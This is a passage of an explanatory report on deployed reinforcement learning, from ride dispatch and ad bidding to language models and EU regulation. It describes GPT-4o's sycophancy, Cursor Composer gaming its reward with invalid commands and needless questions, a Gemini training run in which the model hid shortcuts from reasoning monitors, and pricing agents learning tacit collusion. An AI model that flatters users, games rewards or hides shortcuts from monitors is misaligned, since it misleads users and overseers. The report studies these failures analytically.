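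DiDi switched whole cities between the learned matcher and the old one, so that all the drivers in a city used the same system at any one time. Drivers stay where the last system left them, so if the learned matcher moves them to good locations just before a switch, the old matcher gets the benefit. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues say that switching usually underestimates long-term effects for reasons like this. It can also overestimate them if the learned matcher leaves a shortage of drivers behind. After a full launch in one city, the researchers compared that city with 36 others and estimated a 5.3% gain on an undisclosed mix of metrics. They acknowledge that seasonal changes could explain part of the difference between this estimate and the earlier test result.

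Advertisers compete for the same shoppers, so a test can overstate the benefit of a new bidding policy. If the policy raises purchases for its half of the advertisers from 500 to 550 by taking 50 from the other half, the test shows a 22% advantage (550 against 450), but a full launch would add no purchases. In live tests at Alibaba, the policy of Zhao and colleagues raised purchase value per unit of cost by 35% on ten ads with no keywords in common, but by 6.3% in a one-day test on 1,000 ads, many of them competing. The gain on the 1,000 ads rose to 13% when the agent for each ad also received a reward based on the results of all the ads. The drop from 35% to 6.3% suggests that competition matters, though it may not explain the whole difference because the samples contained different ads. The published results also don't cover advertisers outside the 1,000-ad test, who may have lost some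 of the purchases that the tested ads gained.

Budgets cause a similar error when a test divides shoppers instead of advertisers. Suppose an advertiser has $100 a day, and the new policy spends $70 of it on its half of the shoppers. The old policy has only $30 left, so it produces fewer purchases even if both policies get the same value per dollar. Giving each half its own $50 budget removes this error, but not the competition between advertisers.

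### Learned prices on Tmall

Alibaba began using RL to set the prices of thousands of Tmall products in July 2018. In one version Rawat describes, the policy could choose only from bands within a product's historical price range. The reward was revenue or profit per visitor. During a sale, profit per visitor stayed positive for 500 luxury items priced by RL but turned negative for 2,000 similar items priced by people.

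The company couldn't legally show different customers different prices at the same time, so it used similar products as the control group. But similar products compete for the same buyers. If the software cuts the price of one handbag, that handbag may take sales from another in the control group, which exaggerates the measured gain.

This reward accounted for shoppers' interests only through their willingness to buy. The policy also received information comparing each product with its competitors. A policy that can observe rivals and is rewarded for later profit might learn to keep prices high along with them. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, and high prices are the side effect of these systems that they have studied most closely. A cap based on past prices wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because collusive prices can look ordinary.

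### How simple agents learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products, each with its own learning agent. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-run profit from each price in each situation. They chose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. Each was rewarded only for its own profit, and the agents could not communicate.

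The researchers measured how far profit *π* rose from the competitive level *π_N* toward the level *π_M* that a single monopolist would earn:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

In the main experiment, Δ averaged 85%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The table, calculated from the study's demand formula, shows what a Δ of 85% means for two sellers with a unit cost of 1. It assumes that both charge the same steady price.

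| Situation | Price | Seller's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Learned outcome, Δ = 85% | 1.77 | 0.320 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 0.337 |
| One seller undercuts the learned price | 1.60 | 0.350 |

Customers pay about 20% more than under competition. Such prices are normally hard to sustain because a seller who undercuts gains 0.030 in that period (last row). To find out why the agents didn't undercut, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price once. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both then raised their prices in steps to near the old level. A single period at the competitive price would cost the first seller 0.097, about three times what it gained by undercutting. The agents had learned a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable, though their rewards did not include the other seller's profit.

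Critics doubt that agents would learn to collude this way in a real market. The agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,000 years at one price change a day, and they faced the same opponent throughout. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that collusion broke down when agents met opponents they had not trained with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that the result depends on the learning rule, since agents that also calculated what other prices would have earned ended up much closer to competitive pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin attribute some high prices to agents that stopped exploring too soon. Customers would pay the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy,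 because more exploration would fix that fault but might not stop agents that keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

The objection about speed has weakened. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods. Those agents were already trained on text and did not learn prices by RL, so the experiment shows that the risk extends beyond Q-learning but not that deployed RL systems collude.

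### German fuel stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

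In the 2020 version of the study, adopting the software raised margins by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors but did not raise them at stations without any. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which would fit algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other.

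But nobody outside the companies knew what the algorithms were, and a fixed rule that matches every price cut within minutes can also discourage undercutting. The method may also have mislabelled some stations. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption decisions across each station's brand to predict its own. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weak evidence that RL was responsible.

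### Rulings on shared pricing software

Recent US cases mostly concern competitors that use the same software. Competition law applies more easily to that situation than to separate agents that learn to keep prices high. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The court found that licensing the software did not by itself restrain competition when the hotels had not shared confidential information through it.

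RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, faced a complaint for using private data from competing landlords. In a settlement the US Justice Department proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using such data when recommending rents and to train its models only on data at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 also targets pricing algorithms that several competitors share.

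None of these measures would clearly cover the agents in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues. The agents shared no software provider or private data, and they saw only prices that any customer could see. A price-fixing violation under US law generally requires an agreement, and there was none between the two agents.

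## What happened when language models were trained on feedback from their users?

In the bidding and stock systems, the policy picks a number, and an older formula turns it into a bid or an order. With a language model, the policy writes the whole reply, and no comparable step changes it before it reaches the user.

Companies train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop, in which the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model using the scores. The reward can also come from a direct measurement, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a user accepted a suggestion.

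The usual ways of limiting a policy are hard to apply to language models. BCOOLER could list 100,000 candidate actions and remove those that broke a rule. A language model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments at each step has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 300 fragments, which is too many to list. Software can screen a finished reply for some kinds of content, but no sensor measures how much the reply flatters the user. A language model also has no older controller that can take over a single decision, as the old rules can in a cooling plant. The closest fallback is to return to an earlier version of the model, which then answers all users.

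### User ratings in ChatGPT's reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version told people what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers, which makes it a form of reward hacking.

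OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was.

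In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a risky plan to quit a job. A candid answer scores well on the primary reward, but a flattering one gets more thumbs-up. Adding thumbs-up ratings to the reward can make the flattering answer score higher overall.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with no weight on ratings | **0.80** | 0.60 |
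| Total with 20% of the weight on ratings | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on ratings | 0.68 | **0.72** |

The flattering answer starts to score higher when ratings have a third of the weight. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight toward pleasing the user would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would favour the flattering answer. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

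### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than harm to people looking for reassurance. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. In the last, informal check, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

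None of these experts explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh a vague objection from a few experts against good metrics, and it relied on the metrics.

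The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared, because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had already rewarded the model for getting good ratings. The tests also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but people who enjoy flattery may prefer the flattering model and use it more.

Aggregate results can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a new version gives dangerous encouragement to one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users has about a 60% chance of including no affected users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would affect 50,000 people. OpenAI did not publish the size of its trial.

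The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, some people had been getting advice from the faulty version for four or five days, and the rollback could not undo decisions they had already made.

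### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, states without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, from May 2, is more tentative about the causes.

| Part of the explanation | How the May account puts it |
|---|---|
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
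| OpenAI launched despite the testers' unease because users liked the model | Stated as fact |
| The changes together weakened the primary reward, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made the problem worse | Seen in some cases, no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI established why its review had not stopped the update, but only suspected why training had made the model sycophantic. It could have tested this by retraining the update without the new rating signal, then without the memory changes, and measuring sycophancy each time, but it reports no such experiment. The popular explanation, that the thumbs-up button made ChatGPT sycophantic, is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it.

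OpenAI's accounts also leave it unclear how the company used the ratings before this update. In April, it described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models, but in May it described a reward based on that data as an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it did not explain this in either account.

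### Letting a tester's doubts stop a launch

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which should catch a repeat of this failure. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder. Netflix has to approximate long-term satisfaction with indirect signals, and a chatbot's users may not know for months whether its advice was good.

The company also said it would treat personality, reliability, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This is the more important change, because it could also stop a failure that nobody has written a test for. Its value depends on how often testers have doubts about a version that turns out to be fine. If they had the same doubts about every earlier update, their doubts about this one were little evidence of a problem, and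 a rule that acted on all such doubts would block every launch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, so it presumably had some record of what testers said about them, but it has not published one.

OpenAI also promised an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and release notes that list known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

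### Cursor's reward for staying silent

Users of the code editor Cursor give a narrower kind of feedback. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Frequent bad suggestions distract programmers. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

One solution is a separate filter that hides suggestions unlikely to be accepted. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

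$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance of being accepted is above that threshold. An engineer who wants a threshold of 40% can use rewards of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code, but Cursor has not published the formula.

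The learning method needs data from the current version of the model. YouTube reweighted old records to correct for the difference between policies. Cursor instead releases each new version to users and collects new records, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

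Together, those two figures mean that programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If they had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Programmers therefore got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to encourage. Acceptance is still a proxy for usefulness, since people can accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

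### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Engineers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer well, but the user is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training on the responses of real users instead. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. If the model passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

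In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work.

The first came from a gap in the training data. When Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, Cursor discarded that example before training. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a difficult task. Attempting the task has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while issuing an invalid command brings no penalty. Training made failed attempts less likely but didn't correct invalid commands, so Composer came to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid commands in the data as negative examples.

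The second was harder to recognize as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question. Cursor wanted it to ask some questions, as a good programmer does when instructions are ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and Jackson and colleagues say the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply if they had left it alone. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't say how, or how many users got needless questions in the meantime.

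Tab also gets zero reward when it suggests nothing, and this works well because the programmer just keeps typing. Someone who asks Composer to fix a bug is waiting for an edit, so Composer's reward has to penalize doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because users who are trying to get something done will object. In simulated training, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Cursor has reported unexpected reward hacking in artificial tasks. In these tasks, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and rewards the model for rebuilding it so that the tests pass.

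Their argument is reasonable for broken commands, which leave the user with an unfinished task. It applies less well to GPT-4o, whose trial users liked the sycophantic version. Users are a useful check on a model when they can tell that it has failed them. With code, they can often tell within the hour, but a security flaw in an accepted edit may stay in the program for years, and the edit would count as a success because it was kept.

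Cursor's short cycle lets it correct a bad reward within hours, but also gives it little time to notice one. OpenAI needed a weekend of monitoring to see that its update had gone wrong, and Cursor could release nine versions of Composer in two days.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google's case involves an automatic penalty instead of user feedback, but it shows what can happen when training affects the evidence people use to supervise a model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Engineers read this text, or scan it with software, to check whether a model is solving a problem properly or taking a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

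*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the penalty had worked.

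A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that shortcuts had become more common. The 61% refers to the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning. Over the same run, solution features associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, though this may not match the increase in the number of shortcuts.

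| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention would have fallen by only about a tenth. The much larger drop in terminology suggests that the model also wrote about shortcuts more briefly or vaguely, though the three measures may not cover exactly the same cases.

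An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose a proper solution succeeds 50% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time. The model receives a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.6 for a detected shortcut. The scoring software detects every shortcut that the model mentions and 20% of those it doesn't mention.

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Proper solution | 0.50 |
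| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Shortcut, silent | 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 |

With the penalty, an admitted shortcut scores lower than honest work, as intended, but a silent shortcut scores higher than either. If the scoring software can't see the reasoning, a shortcut scores 0.78 whether or not the model mentions it, so hiding it doesn't raise the score. Google's report describes a comparable run in which the software couldn't see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the silence, although the comparison involves only two runs. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

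Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. In the invented example, that policy keeps shortcuts visible, but they still earn as much reward as before. To reduce shortcuts, engineers have to get better at detecting them in the solutions, which is also where Google found that they had increased.

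## How complete is the public record, and what must companies disclose?

Outsiders know about Google's accident with the reasoning penalty only because the company described it. Most of what outsiders know about reinforcement learning in industry also comes from the companies that use it. The people who write about a system usually work for its owner, and the owner decides whether they publish.

### Why published gains run high

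Selective publication can inflate reported results even when every company tests honestly. Suppose 100 companies each build a controller that truly improves its main metric by 1%, and each measures the gain in a live test with a standard error of one percentage point. About 17 of them will measure a gain of 1.96% or more, enough to count as statistically significant. If only those 17 publish, the average published gain will be about 2.5%.

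Few companies have a reinforcement learning system to report on. Rawat traces almost every confirmed deployment to a handful of very large technology firms, which make so many decisions that a gain of a fraction of a percent is worth the engineering. The one exception in the survey is a budget hotel chain, which reduced the policy's action to a single discount that managers could understand.

Finance appears in the survey only through tests on historical data. In one test, a policy learned from a year and a half of NASDAQ records how to sell a block of shares within a few minutes. Replaying past data can't show how other traders would have reacted to the policy's orders. Rawat also doesn't count the Alibaba bidding study by Wu and colleagues as a deployment, because they claim industrial use but report only results on datasets.

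Rawat attributes the absence of finance and healthcare to the difficulty of experimenting safely on live decisions. Secrecy could also explain the gap in finance, since a trading firm has good reason not to disclose a profitable policy. The gap in healthcare partly reflects what the survey counts. Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials in which RL helped personalize health support in everyday life.

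Published accounts also leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge a system. YouTube, Facebook and Netflix describe what goes into their rewards but withhold the formula or the weights. Rawat argues that a deployment paper should report the business result and also operational measurements, such as how often the system breaks a limit, how old its data are and how often it retrains. Rawat's examples include how often BCOOLER hands control back to the old rules, which the BCOOLER paper doesn't report.

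### Withdrawals leave few traces

OpenAI documented its April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o unusually well, but it had little choice because users had already seen the fault. If a cooling plant went back to its old rules, nobody outside would notice. The BCOOLER paper covers only the trial period, so it can't show whether either plant still uses the system.

Companies and researchers more often publish reasons for not adopting RL than reasons for dropping it. Netflix judged an RL version of its newest ranker too expensive to train. According to Rawat's survey, a well-tuned base-stock rule beats off-the-shelf deep RL on classic inventory problems. The survey also notes that when a company's decisions don't affect the data it will see later, a forecast followed by a fixed rule can match a more elaborate learned system at much lower engineering cost. Any of these reasons could lead a company to replace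 a working RL system with something simpler, but these examples don't show how often that happens.

### Nine predictions about running computer services

There is a large research literature on RL for service orchestration, which means deciding how many copies of a program to run, on which machines, and how to share work among them. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, who work in the field, report in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) that RL has not reached production at scale there after more than a decade of research. Google's Autopilot, for example, uses recent statistics and a supervised model instead.

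The usual explanation is that learned controllers cope badly with real conditions. To test this, Khilji and colleagues took three influential systems: DeepRM, which allocates computing resources; Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs; and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which adds and removes copies of a service. They tested each with delayed readings, a workload with more extreme jobs, and small adversarial changes to what the policy observes. Before running the tests, they predicted in writing that, for all nine combinations of system and disturbance, the learned system would do worse than the non-learning controller supplied with its code.

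Seven of the nine predictions failed. In several cases the learned system did better because it was compared with a weak alternative, so the failures are weaker evidence for RL than they seem. The clearest example is the autoscaler, which Khilji and colleagues compared first with the simple controller supplied with its simulator, and then with one that follows the rules of Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software. Positive numbers in the table mean the learned system had the lower cost.

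| Condition | Advantage over supplied controller | Advantage over Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| More extreme jobs | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Hostile changes to observations | −91.0 | −36.8 |

When readings arrive late, the supplied controller keeps adding copies in response to an overload it has already dealt with. It then removes too many when machines are idle, so the number of copies swings between its upper and lower limits. The Kubernetes-style controller prevents most of this swinging because it doesn't respond to small deviations and waits five minutes before removing copies. With a target for machine utilization of 60% or more instead of 50%, it also outperformed the learned system under delay.

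The table also shows why the number of predictions that came true is uninformative. The two that did are the last two entries in the middle column. The learned system lost in both, but it had already been losing without any disturbance.

In the autoscaler tests, the learned system made about 1,500 configuration changes in each test period, while the supplied controller made 56. This difference barely affected the score because the cost formula gave configuration changes a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.90 for missed service targets and 0.09 for resources. An operator who worries about constant changes would want to see the number of changes separately.

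The other two systems, DeepRM and Decima, had different problems. Because of how DeepRM's test handled outdated commands, the competing method did nothing in 69% of the steps with late readings. Handling those commands differently cut DeepRM's lead by 63%. Decima's original paper reports a 21% improvement on a real computing cluster, but the released code contains only a simulator and lacks the strongest competing scheduler. In that simulator, Khilji and colleagues measured a 3% improvement over the best competing scheduler in the released evaluation. Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that they wrote, so their results cast doubt on the evidence for the 21% figure but not on whether Decima works.

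The study covers three systems, two of them from overlapping teams, and runs entirely in simulators that leave out competition between programs for the same hardware, so it can't establish how any of them would perform in production. Khilji and colleagues blame publication incentives, which they say reward gains over convenient rivals. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not study how authors or reviewers make decisions. Their experiments do show that the choice of rival can change a reported advantage about fortyfold. The same problem recurs in the dispute over AlphaChip.

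### Predicted difficulties and reported ones

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), a paper by researchers at Google and DeepMind, listed nine practical difficulties before most accounts of deployment appeared.

| Challenge listed in 2019 | A later example |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed logs | BCOOLER's early model ignored settings that the old rules had never varied |
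| Little data from the real system | BCOOLER gathered about 10,000 examples a month |
| Very many possible actions | YouTube's policy picks from millions of videos |
| Safety limits | BCOOLER had 83, and some conflicted |
| Hidden or changing conditions | A chiller's thermometer readings jumped after recalibration |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Netflix revises its proxy reward after live tests |
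| Operators who want explanations | The hotel chain's managers accepted a single discount |
| Decisions in real time | MuZero-RC skips its search when encoding |
| Long delays | Netflix predicts whether a member will finish a series weeks later |

The list of challenges matched later experience well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned that operators often assume safety limits without stating them, and BCOOLER's engineers later found the same. The two sources are not fully independent, because Cosmin Paduraru worked on both BCOOLER and the follow-up in which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the challenges on simulated control tasks.

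Companies mostly avoided these difficulties instead of solving them. The 2019 paper anticipated an algorithm that could handle all nine, but deployed systems usually give the learner one small decision inside an existing program. It also advised against relying on a fallback controller, but BCOOLER's design depended on one. In 2026, Gazi and colleagues still name two of these difficulties as the main obstacles: too little interaction with the real setting, and settings that change so much that engineers have to redesign the system.

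The list omits some of the later problems, such as control groups that compete with the test group for drivers or customers, and operators who stop questioning a system that is usually right.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also recommended reporting violations of each limit separately, showing each part of the reward, and checking results for the worst-served user, details that an average can hide.

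### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers publish a document stating what their system optimizes, and keep updating it after launch. Existing formats, such as the model card, describe a trained model at one moment. They don't record why the designers chose an objective, or what happened once the system began to affect people.

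Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that the document should cover. A warehouse controller uses control feedback when it reacts to the current state, such as by sending work around a blocked aisle. It uses behaviour feedback when it retrains on last week's results. Exogenous feedback occurs when the system changes the world outside its specification, for example if faster deliveries lead customers to order later in the day.

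A Reward Report has six sections. The one below is for an invented controller that decides which order each packing station receives next.

| Section | Entry at launch |
|---|---|
| System details | In use from March 1, run by the warehouse operations team |
| Optimization intent | Pack more orders per hour. Reward of 1 per packed order. Also monitored: orders over 24 hours old, packers' injuries. Known failures: none |
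| Institutional interface | Affects packers and customers. Packers can ask the shift manager to suspend it |
| Implementation | Trained on six months of logs, retrained weekly |
| Evaluation | 8% more orders per hour in simulation, 3% more in a two-week live trial |
| System maintenance | Review every three months, or at once if over 2% of orders are more than 24 hours old |

The last section also contains a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other documentation. Suppose that by April 20 the share of old orders reaches 4%, which triggers a review. The engineers find that a one-item order takes a minute to pack and an eight-item order takes five. Each order earns a reward of 1, so small orders earn 1 per minute and large ones 0.2, and the controller therefore keeps postponing the large ones. The engineers change the reward to 1 per item. Large orders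 now earn 1.6 per minute, which could leave small ones waiting instead, so the engineers also add a rule that any order over 20 hours old goes first.

The changelog would record the fault, the new reward and the new rule. A reader could then see that the 3% gain was measured with a reward the warehouse no longer uses, and ask for a new trial.

An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposes that regulators and courts use these documents too, including as evidence for people harmed by a system. But a company that expects its changelog to be used in court has a reason to write less in it. The system's owner also supplies most of the facts. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) suggests adding users' comments and crowd-sourced data, which readers could use to check the owner's account.

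The main example from Gilbert and colleagues is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. They wrote the report themselves with help from the chatbot's designers, which shows that a company's engineers will cooperate on such a document. Adoption would mean that the company kept its own report up to date. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports on a film recommender, a traffic-control project and MuZero.

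### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this record compulsory, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, who develop the systems, must build them to log events automatically (Article 12). Deployers, who use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26).

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

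Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious damage to health, property or the environment, but providers would not have to file an incident report for a controller that only wastes energy for a year.

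None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as infrastructure and employment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The Annex III rules were originally due on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the timetable has changed but the substantive duties have not.

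### Which optimizers fall outside the Act

Infrastructure software counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires such a component to be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems intended solely for "performance optimisation", which describes most industrial uses of RL.

In *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission gives examples based on draft guidelines. The table includes these examples and shows how the same rules probably apply to other systems.

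| System | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Commission example |
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Commission example |
| Forecasts of electricity demand to optimize a grid | No | Commission example |
| Energy-saving cooling with separate safety controls | Probably not | Purpose is optimization |
| Video compression, chip layout, ad bidding, stock control | Probably not | Not a listed use |
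| Video and social media recommenders | Generally not | Not a listed use |
| Software that assigns work using people's behaviour or traits | Yes | Worker management |

The Digital Services Act places separate duties on the largest recommenders. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose language models has applied since August 2025.

The last row could cover some dispatch systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the management of workers and access to self-employment among the high-risk uses. There is a good case that a dispatch system isn't high-risk if it uses only fares and locations, but one that also ranks drivers by their past cancellations probably is. The invented warehouse controller would probably be high-risk too if its engineers had it use each packer's past speed to decide who gets which order.

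For infrastructure, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do, so the test can miss an optimizer's side effects. For example, the European Commission places a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances outside the high-risk class. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link to the harm. A cooling controller whose stated purpose is to save energy could also fall outside the class, even if a mistake might overheat a building.

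Where the Act applies, it comes close to requiring a Reward Report. Under Annex IV, providers must document what the system is designed to optimize for and the relevant changes they make over its lifetime. But this technical file is for the authorities. The public gets a database with short descriptions of most Annex III systems, while infrastructure systems are listed in national registers instead.
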